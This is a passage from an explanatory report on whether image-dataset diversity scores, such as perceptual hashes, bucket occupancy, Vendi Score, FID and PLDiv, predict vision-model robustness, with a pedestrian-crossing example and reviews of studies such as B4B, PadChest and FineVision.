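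Unlike a distinct count or a mean distance, recall compares one set of images with another, and developers could choose the second set to suit their purpose. The team at the crossing could replace the generated images with its training images, and the real images with a month of footage from the working camera. Recall would then be the share of camera frames whose bucket contains at least one training image, which is much closer to what the team needs to know. It still wouldn't show whether one training image is enough, and it would account for an overturned lorry only if the camera had recorded one that month.

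### Bucket occupancy in B4B

Bucket occupancy has had its clearest success in computer security. Some companies sell online access to an encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings. A thief can send it many images and train a copy on the embeddings it returns. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence based on the idea that an honest customer usually sends images for one task, whereas a thief needs embeddings from all over the embedding space.

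Their system places every embedding that a customer receives into one of 4,096 buckets and keeps track of the share c that the customer has filled. It adds random noise to the embeddings with a standard deviation that, under the settings in their main test, comes to

10^−6 × (10^(7.5c) − 1)

When c is 30 per cent, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0002, which is harmless. At 80 per cent the standard deviation is 1, and noise of about 0.5 was already enough to reduce classifiers trained on the embeddings to random guessing.

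The defence works because datasets differ in the share of buckets they fill. Datasets for single tasks, such as reading house numbers or recognising clothes, filled less than 30 per cent after 50,000 images. ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, filled about 80 per cent after around 100,000. With the defence in place, an honest customer's accuracy on one standard task fell only from 90.4 to 90.2 per cent. An encoder stolen with 100,000 ImageNet images scored 12.0 per cent on the same task, compared with 68.1 per cent without the defence.

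Dubiński and colleagues warn against using too many or too few buckets. With too many, nearly every image gets its own, so the number of filled buckets roughly equals the number of images. Even a narrow dataset fills most of the buckets if there are too few. They chose 4,096 by experiment for the encoders they were protecting.

B4B therefore shows that occupancy can separate a very broad collection from a narrow one. For the crossing, the developers need a much finer distinction. Datasets from one street in dry weather and from the same street in all weathers are both narrow compared with ImageNet, and the B4B experiments do not test whether occupancy would distinguish them. Dubiński and colleagues also had a different aim, which was to measure how much of an encoder's space a customer had seen. A thief whose images fill 80 per cent of the buckets has enough variety to copy the encoder, but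 that does not show that the same images would train a detector to find people in the rain.

### Unrelated images and missed copies

Aubin and colleagues report that when the DCT-based hash was applied to images from the web, the groups it found at a Hamming distance of 2 contained copies that people could not tell apart. But unrelated images could be even closer, because the hash records the broad layout and their layouts were nearly the same. One group at a distance of 1 contained pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each a small object on a plain background. Another group at that distance contained a pill icon, a shoe and a memory card, each in the centre of a white picture.

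A pedestrian detector must find small objects against plain backgrounds. Shrinking a frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels to an 8 × 8 grid makes each square stand for 240 × 135 pixels. A distant pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall covers about 12 per cent of one square. If her clothes are 80 levels darker than the road, the square darkens by only about 10 levels. This changes at most a bit or two of the average hash, and often none. The frames with and without her then count as the same image, although their correct labels differ.

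The hashes of real copies can also be far apart. Aubin and colleagues found that flipping or cropping an image, or replacing its background, can produce hash distances as large as those between unrelated images. When these distances overlap, no threshold can separate altered copies from unrelated images.

Kirchhoff and colleagues measured missed copies in about 565,000 three-dimensional medical scans they collected from 1,034 public datasets. Their 4,096-bit hash reduces each scan to a 16 × 16 × 16 grid and gives each cell a 1 if it is brighter than the median and a 0 otherwise. They flagged two scans as duplicates if their hashes differed in at most 100 bits, or about 2.4 per cent.

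The hash almost never flagged a pair wrongly at this threshold. When the researchers examined 1,000 flagged pairs by hand, 989 were real duplicates. They also examined 4,000 unflagged pairs, each made up of a scan and its closest candidate, and found 974 duplicates. Many of these were different reconstructions of one scan, or images of the same patient at different times after an injection of contrast dye. The researchers deliberately sampled pairs at various distances, so these figures don't give the overall share of duplicates that the hash misses.

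The study identified 118,487 duplicate pairs, of which the standard procedure found 56,051, or 47 per cent. The researchers found the rest by adjusting the procedure for particular datasets, for example by limiting the range of brightness first, and by tracing by hand which datasets had reused others. They regard the total as a lower bound. They also note that the hash doesn't tolerate changes such as rotation, flipping, cropping and padding, since each moves the body to different cells of the grid. Someone who counted distinct hashes in this collection would therefore treat many copies as new material.

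### What an embedding leaves out

Hashing embeddings avoids some of these errors, because a trained network can recognise a cropped or flipped copy. After using the DCT-based hash, Aubin and colleagues ran a second pass with SSCD, a network trained to detect copies. They removed images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. This removed another 5.22 million images, including many cropped or recoloured copies.

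However, SSCD is barely sensitive to text. Two bar charts made from the same template had a similarity of 0.92, although their titles and data were completely different. Two pictures that combined the same portrait with different quotations had a similarity of 0.91. The procedure would delete one picture from each pair as a duplicate. The simpler hash distinguished the bar charts better, placing them 20 bits apart.

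Locality-sensitive hashing can't restore information that the embedding lacks. A similarity of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, so a random hyperplane through the origin would give the two charts the same bit 87 per cent of the time. Other encoders miss other differences. Dubiński and colleagues mention that many encoders return similar embeddings for an image and for artificially altered versions of it, so thieves pay for one embedding and use it for all the versions.

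For the crossing, the score therefore depends on how the encoder was trained. If its developers taught it to disregard brightness, frames taken at dusk may fall into the same buckets as frames taken at noon. Adding the dusk frames could then improve the model a great deal while leaving the occupancy unchanged. With an encoder that is very sensitive to the colour of the sky, each new sunset over an empty road would fill another bucket and raise the occupancy, even if the frames did little to improve the model.

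### No labels, conditions or future use

Even a perfect measure of visual similarity would leave out much of what determines robustness, because none of these statistics uses the labels. Relabelling every pedestrian in the training set as a bollard would not change the number of distinct hashes, the mean distance or the bucket occupancy, but a detector trained on that data would learn to classify pedestrians as bollards. For the same reason, the statistics can't show whether the data supports a false rule such as "yellow means sign". Adding more yellow signs might raise the score as much as adding people in yellow raincoats, although only the raincoats would provide evidence against the rule.

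The statistics also don't show which conditions a dataset covers, such as whether it includes rain at dusk. The team therefore can't use a mean distance of 29 to decide what to film next, as they could with a measure of condition coverage. Except for recall against footage from the working camera, the statistics don't depend on where the model will be used. The same 10,000 frames get the same score whether the city installs the detector at the crossing where it filmed them or in a tunnel.

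A hash statistic could still predict robustness in practice if datasets with higher scores also contained more of the conditions that matter. The uses described here compare networks, generators and customers of an encoder. None of them tests this possibility, which would involve training vision models on datasets with different hash scores and comparing their performance under a shift.

### Removing duplicates

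Finding duplicates is much easier, and hashes do it with little computation and storage. A 64-bit hash takes 8 bytes, so the hashes of 100 million images fit into 800 megabytes. Aubin and colleagues removed about 21.6 million images by looking for repeated web addresses and matching DCT-based hashes. Deduplication, including the SSCD pass, took only about 2 to 3 per cent of the computing time they used for the dataset. Hospitals can also use hashes to compare collections without exchanging the scans, and Kirchhoff and colleagues have published about 526,000 hashes for this purpose.

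Removing duplicates also makes other measures of diversity more accurate. Kirchhoff and colleagues removed 40,635 redundant scans, which reduced their collection by 7.2 per cent. After they counted the many datasets from one large repository as a single source, 136 of the remaining 253 sources shared images with another. A developer who combined these datasets and counted them as independent sources would overestimate their variety. If copies of the same scan ended up in both the training and test sets, the developer would also overestimate how well the model handles new patients.

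At the crossing, a program could group the 90,000 frames from two dry weeks by near-identical hashes and keep a few from each group. This would save labelling costs and prevent a van parked for an hour from dominating the set. But a distant pedestrian may not change any bit of the hash, so the discarded frames could include the only one with a person in it. Before deleting any frames, the team should run its existing detector on all of them and set aside those in which it finds something, even with low confidence.

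## Whether diversity scores predict performance

Finding the best training set by training a detector on every candidate takes a lot of computation. Developers could avoid this work if datasets with higher diversity scores reliably produced better models. Several studies test whether they do by scoring training sets, training a model on each and comparing the scores with the models' results. Some scores predict accuracy on ordinary test images fairly well, but few of the studies measured accuracy under a shift. The most successful prediction under a shift came from measuring how close each training set was to the target images rather than how diverse it was.

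### Digits and chest X-rays

Sourget and colleagues compared eight scores, five of which use the images. One is the Inception Score. Three are versions of the Vendi Score, which compare images by their pixels, by the directions of their edges, or by embeddings from a network called Inception. The fifth, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the average and spread of a dataset's embeddings with those of a reference set, in this case the test images. It measures closeness rather than diversity, and lower values mean a closer match. The other three scores measure variety in the text attached to the images, by wording or by meaning, and in metadata such as the patient's age.

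The first experiments used MorphoMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that a program can make thinner, thicker, fractured or swollen. Five training sets had 60,000 images each, all of a single type, and four had 120,000 images each, half plain and half altered in one way. The test set had 10,000 images of each type, so every model was tested on types missing from its training data.

All nine models performed almost equally well, with AUCs from 0.989 to 0.994 (AUC is a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing). The pixel version of the Vendi Score was highest for the thin digits, which produced one of the two worst models. The Inception version was highest for the mixture of plain and swollen digits, which produced the best model. Because the models differed so little, the digit results are weak evidence for or against any score.

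The second collection, PadChest, contains chest X-rays that a Spanish hospital took with two scanners, one made by Philips and one by Imaging Dynamics. The models had to detect pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse. Here, the AUC is the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumothorax a higher score than a random one without it. The researchers trained separate models on all the training images, on images of only one sex, and on images from only one scanner, then tested every model on the same mixture of both sexes and both scanners.

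| Training set | Images | With pneumothorax | Inception Score | Vendi Score, pixels | Vendi Score, Inception | FID | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86,460 | 306 | 2.30 | 2.96 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
| Women | 42,823 | 110 | 2.21 | 3.09 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
| Men | 43,625 | 196 | 2.35 | 2.75 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
| Philips | 43,047 | 270 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics | 43,413 | 36 | 1.91 | 2.56 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

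The Inception Score and the Inception version of the Vendi Score were both highest for the Philips images, which produced the second-worst model. Sourget and colleagues compared each score's ranking of the five sets with their ranking by AUC. Among the image and metadata scores, only FID had a rank correlation above 0.4, at 0.7 on the values in the table. The score for how much the radiology reports varied in meaning reached 0.8, although its values for the five sets were identical to two decimal places.

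Five training sets are very few for testing whether a diversity score predicts performance. A random ordering of five sets would have a rank correlation with performance of 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time.

The researchers also asked a radiology resident what makes a collection of chest X-rays diverse. The resident named the scanner first, because manufacturers process the raw signal differently and give the images different textures. Doctors learn that some diseases are more common in men or in women, but they mainly use this to judge how likely a diagnosis is, since the disease looks the same in both. Restricting the data to one scanner raised FID far more than restricting it to one sex, which is consistent with the resident's view. The researchers interviewed only one doctor, though, and other specialists might have different priorities.

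### How a second scanner created a shortcut

Sourget and colleagues found that adding a second scanner led to shortcut learning, in which a model learns a false rule like "yellow means sign". If the scanner is the main source of diversity, adding a second one should have made the model more robust.

Pneumothorax appeared in 270 of the 43,047 Philips training images and only 36 of the 43,413 from Imaging Dynamics, making it about 7.5 times as common in the Philips images. Telling the two scanners' image textures apart is probably much easier than finding a thin line of air beside a lung. A network trained on both scanners can therefore reduce its error by treating the Philips texture as a sign of pneumothorax. A network trained on one scanner can't learn this rule, because all its images have the same texture.

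The researchers noticed the problem when they followed the model's predictions during training. When they trained it on all the images, it was least confident about three of the test images with pneumothorax, all from Imaging Dynamics scanners. It did better on those three when they trained it only on Philips images. Three images would be too few to establish a shortcut, but the far more numerous healthy patients also showed a clear separation by scanner.

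The model trained on all the images may also have used the scanner as a shortcut. Of the 77 test images with pneumothorax, 74 came from the Philips scanner, which took only about half of the healthy ones. A program that ranked every Philips image above every Imaging Dynamics image, without examining the lungs, would have an AUC of about 0.73. The model trained on all the images had an AUC of 0.796 overall, but only 0.636 among Philips images, where the scanner's texture can't help. The model trained on Philips images alone had an AUC of 0.607 on the same images, so adding the second scanner's images improved detection of pneumothorax much less than one would conclude from the overall figures.

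This also complicates the comparison of scores, because a score can appear to predict performance when models can use a shortcut on the test. The three training sets with both scanners had the lowest FIDs and the highest AUCs, but part of their advantage in AUC probably came from the shortcut. When AUC is measured only on the Philips test images, its rank correlation is 0.5 with the same FID values and 0.7 with the Inception Score.

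The developers at the crossing could make the same mistake by adding footage from a second camera on a quiet side street, because the look of that camera's images would then predict an empty road.

### The effective number of images

Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure the diversity of a forest. A count of species treats two kinds of oak as being as different as an oak and a fern. Similarity-sensitive diversity corrects for this by calculating an effective number, which is the number of equally common and completely different items that would be just as diverse. The general formula is

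D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

Here pᵢ is item i's share of the collection, and (Zp)ᵢ is the item's average similarity to the whole collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher values of q give rare items less weight. The formula is undefined at q = 1, so ecologists use its limit there.

With q = 0 and equal shares, each image contributes 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every image in the set, including 1 for itself. The effective number is the sum of these contributions.

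Suppose a dataset has three dry frames of the crossing and one rainy frame. The dry frames have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the rainy one. Each dry frame's similarities add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 3, so it contributes 1/3. The rainy frame's add up to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.6, so it contributes 1/1.6, or about 0.63. The effective number is 3 × 1/3 + 0.63, or about 1.6 images out of four. At q = 2, it falls to about 1.5 because the rainy frame counts for less.

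At q = 0, an image completely unlike all the others adds 1 to the effective number, however large the dataset. But if the program gives the only picture of an overturned lorry a similarity of just 0.1 to each of 10,000 other frames, its total similarity is about 1,001 and it adds only 0.001.

Couch, Arnaout and Arnaout (2024), in *Beyond Size and Class Balance*, tested this kind of diversity on seven collections of medical images, including microscope slides, CT scans, X-rays and ultrasound. They drew about 4,600 subsets with different sizes and proportions of each class, trained the same type of network on each subset, and tested each network on a fixed set from the same collection. They computed the similarity between images from the differences between their pixels.

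The best single predictor of balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was A₀, which amounts to the sum of the effective number of images in each class at q = 0. It explained 67 per cent of the variation, while class balance explained 54 per cent and the number of images a little over a third. The subsets with the highest A₀ typically produced models 8 per cent better than the largest subsets.

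This is the strongest result in favour of a general diversity score, but it concerns ordinary accuracy. All the subsets for a given test came from one parent collection, so none of them added a new hospital or scanner, and the study reports no separate test under shift. Couch and colleagues also varied the class balance as widely as possible, which favours scores that depend on the labels. The best pair of predictors, size and a related score called A₁, explained 79 per cent of the variation, while size and class balance explained 74 per cent. Accounting for similarity between images therefore added a little to what a developer could learn by counting the images in each class.

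### Shape and spread in embedding space

Other scores describe how a dataset's embeddings are arranged. Persistent homology starts with each embedding as a separate cluster, then joins embeddings at gradually increasing distances. A cluster's lifetime is the distance at which it merges with another. The method can also record loops, which form at one distance and fill in at a larger one.

In *Predict Training Data Quality via Its Geometry in Metric Space*, Ba, Abolhasani and Pan (2025) tested scores based on these lifetimes. They used text data, so their results are only indirect evidence about images. From each of several collections they chose 500 training examples from the core of the data, from its edges or at random, and trained a language model to classify texts. Average accuracy was 83.6 per cent with core examples, 83.2 per cent with edge examples and 84.5 per cent with random ones.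 The edge examples had the highest Vendi Score but gave the lowest average accuracy.

Ba and colleagues conclude that persistent homology predicts the quality of training data and that the Vendi Score does not. One of their scores, the shortest cluster lifetime, ranks the three kinds of subset in the same order as accuracy does. But they tried several scores, and the accuracies differ by only about one percentage point, with standard deviations between 1.3 and 2.1 points. They also measured only ordinary accuracy.

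A year later, Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective*, proposed a score called PLDiv:

PLDiv = ¼ × the sum of the squared lifetimes

Suppose three embeddings lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 5. Clusters merge at distances of 1 and 4, so PLDiv is (1 + 16)/4 = 4.25. An exact copy of one of the points merges at distance 0 and adds nothing. Moving the last point from 5 to 9 raises the score to (1 + 64)/4 = 16.25. A single unusual image can therefore raise the score a lot, which is helpful if it shows an overturned lorry but not if it is a corrupted frame.

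PLDiv agreed with people's ratings of the variety in a set of sentences about as well as other diversity scores, or better. On coloured handwritten digits, it rose almost perfectly in line with the number of different digits in the set. The number of images could explain some of this agreement, because the researchers added more images with each new digit. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, PLDiv rose from 46.5 for 5,000 images to 232.9 for 40,000. The paper does not report the accuracy of any model trained on the datasets it scores, under ordinary or shifted conditions.

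Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, measured how evenly a dataset's embeddings vary in different directions. They combined more than 200 public sources into a collection for training vision-language models, which answer questions about images. If pᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i, their two scores are

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

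If two directions each have half of the variance, the effective rank and the participation ratio are both 2. If one has 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, the effective rank is about 1.4 and the participation ratio about 1.2. The researchers trained the same small model on FineVision and on three older collections, then averaged its accuracy over 11 standard tests.

| Collection | Images (millions) | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Average accuracy (%) |
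|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 | 268 | 87 | 35.9 |
| The Cauldron | 2.0 | 324 | 129 | 38.9 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 | 360 | 153 | 44.6 |
| FineVision | 17.3 | 359 | 183 | 49.6 |

The participation ratio ranks the collections in the same order as accuracy does. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that FineVision did better than Cambrian because its variety is more balanced, but FineVision also has more than three times as many images and was selected and cleaned differently. The four collections differ in too many ways for a comparison to separate these causes. The embeddings came from SSCD, the copy-detection network that barely responds to text, although several of the tests involve reading documents and charts. The tests measured ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether a more even spread of embeddings would help under a shift.

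### Distance from a target domain

A developer who has images from the place where the model will work can compare the training data with them directly. *Visual DNA* (Ramtoula, Gadd and colleagues) does this by passing each dataset through a pretrained network and recording a histogram of each artificial neuron's response strengths. It then calculates how much one dataset's histogram would have to be rearranged to match the other's, and averages this distance over the neurons.

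They tested the method using earlier results for a model that labels every pixel of an image. Other researchers had trained the model separately on each of seven datasets, most of them street scenes, and tested each version on all seven. Scores varied widely when the training and test datasets differed. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model trained on one street dataset scored 69.7 on another, but one trained on city streets scored 0.2 on indoor scenes.

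Ramtoula and colleagues ranked the training sets for each target by distance, without using the target's labels. The performance at each place in their ranking differed from that in the true ranking by an average of 0.76 points. The average difference was 1.66 points when they ranked by Fréchet distance, computed with the same network, and about 15 points for random rankings.

This is much better evidence of predicting performance under a shift than any of the general diversity scores has. The distance is also practical to measure, since in another of their experiments it stabilized with about 400 images from one of the two datasets. The developers could collect that many frames from a new crossing in a morning, although the frames would need to cover different weather and times of day.

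The seven datasets differ from each other far more than footage of a street in dry weather differs from footage of the same street in rain, so the method might rank similar datasets less accurately. An event as rare as the overturned lorry also barely affects the method's results, just as it barely affects the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

### Counting conditions instead

Measuring condition coverage takes more work than computing a diversity score, because someone has to label each image by weather, light and every other listed factor. But a developer can then see which conditions have few or no images and film those next.

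Two example datasets have four images each. The first shows four different crossings, all on dry days, and any two of its images have a similarity of 0.3. The second shows one crossing in dry weather and in rain, by day and at dusk, and any two of its images have a similarity of 0.7. For this example, one image is enough to cover a condition.

| | Four crossings, dry days | One crossing, four conditions |
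|---|---|---|
| Effective number of images (q = 0) | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Listed values covered (dry, rain, day, dusk) | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Combinations covered | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Shows rain at dusk | No | Yes |

The first dataset has the higher diversity score but contains no rain or dusk. If the city wants a detector for the one crossing in all weathers, the second dataset is probably the better choice. For detectors at crossings across a dry region, the first may be better. Each dataset's diversity score is the same for either use.

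The PadChest results show that developers should also count how often each condition occurs with each label. The full training set has about 43,000 images from each scanner, so it looks balanced when counted by scanner alone. But it has 270 pneumothorax images from one scanner and only 36 from the other. At the crossing, it would be useful to count rainy frames with and without a pedestrian separately.

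Labelling takes the most effort. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, automated it for driving scenes lasting 5 to 15 seconds. Their list of labels comes from a study of human drivers and covers 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. They trained a vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes and used it to label another 80,000. They then trained a much smaller network to produce the same labels from data the car's software had already computed. The small network took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

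The small network had an average F1 score of 0.80, and the large model had 0.84. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that a model reports. Yildiz and colleagues compared both models' output with labels mostly produced by an automated system of expert rules, so the scores don't measure agreement with careful human labelling.

Labelling errors matter most for rare conditions. Suppose a conflict occurs in 10 of 90,000 scenes, and a program reports all 10 but also wrongly reports it in one scene in a thousand. The program would report about 100 examples, about 90 of them wrong, and the developers might conclude that they had enough. A person should therefore check the examples of any rare condition before the team counts it as covered.

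Coverage measures only what is on a list. SCOUT's 68 conflicts do not include weather or light, so a dataset recorded entirely on sunny days could contain all of them. Coverage also leaves out events that nobody listed, such as the overturned lorry. Even a listed factor can hide a difference. PadChest records each scanner's manufacturer but not the algorithm that processed the image, which the radiology resident considered important. A developer could therefore cover both manufacturers and still lack an algorithm that another hospital uses. The SCOUT study did not test whether datasets with better coverage produce more robust models.

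### Training with one condition held out

Developers can't tell from a count of conditions whether a missing one matters, because a model may handle it by combining what it learned from others. They can find out by removing a condition they already have. They train one detector on all the conditions and another on a set without, say, the images of rain at dusk. They replace the removed images with the same number from the other conditions to keep the dataset the same size, then test both detectors on images of rain at dusk that neither was trained on.

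The table gives invented results for three such tests.

| Condition held out | Pedestrians missed with the condition in training | Pedestrians missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rain by day | 5% | 6% |
| Dry weather at dusk | 6% | 15% |
| Rain at dusk | 9% | 11% |

The other images largely make up for a lack of rainy daytime images, so the team could manage with few of these. Leaving out images of dry weather at dusk more than doubles the miss rate in those conditions. If each test uses 1,000 pedestrians, differences of one or two points could be chance, and the team should retrain each detector several times before relying on differences that small.

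Removing a combination of conditions is a milder test than removing one condition entirely. A detector trained without rain at dusk has still seen dusk in dry weather. The team would have to remove every dusk image to find out whether daytime images prepare the detector for dusk.

The digit experiment in effect tested whether diversity scores predict performance. When Sourget and colleagues trained on plain and swollen digits, the model learned all the altered types more easily, although fractured digits improved less. Training on plain and thin digits helped mainly with thin ones. Both training sets had two types and 120,000 images, so counting types or images would not have distinguished them. The pixel and edge versions of the Vendi Score were both higher for the set with thin digits, even though training on it helped less with other types. FID correctly ranked the set with swollen digits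 as better, but only because the researchers could compare each set with the test images.

A network pretrained on web images has probably seen rain already, so removing rain from the developers' own footage shows only whether they need to add more. Labelling mistakes can also leave some rainy frames in the training set, making the performance gap look smaller than it is. Developers can withhold only conditions they have recognised, so good results are at most weak evidence that the network will handle others.

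### No known direct test of hash statistics

None of these studies scored training images with a hash statistic. There seems to be no published experiment that trains vision models on datasets with different hash statistics and compares the models' robustness to typical or black-swan shifts. The case against using hash statistics to predict robustness is therefore based on how hashes work and on evidence about other scores.

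The evidence from other scores is mixed. The pixel version of the Vendi Score is probably the closest to a perceptual hash, since both depend on the pattern of light and dark. It predicted performance poorly on digits and X-rays. But Couch and colleagues also measured similarity from pixels, and their score predicted ordinary accuracy well when applied within each class. A hash statistic computed separately for each class might do the same, but their result gives no reason to expect such a statistic to predict accuracy in rain if the dataset contains no rain.

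An experiment could settle much of this at moderate cost. Researchers could build four training sets of equal size from the same labelled footage, one for each combination of a high or low number of distinct hashes and wide or narrow coverage of weather and light. They would keep the share of images with pedestrians the same in all four. They would then train several detectors on each set and test them in every listed condition and on unusual incidents that nobody used in choosing the images. If detectors trained on sets with more distinct hashes did better even where coverage was the same, the hash count would be useful.
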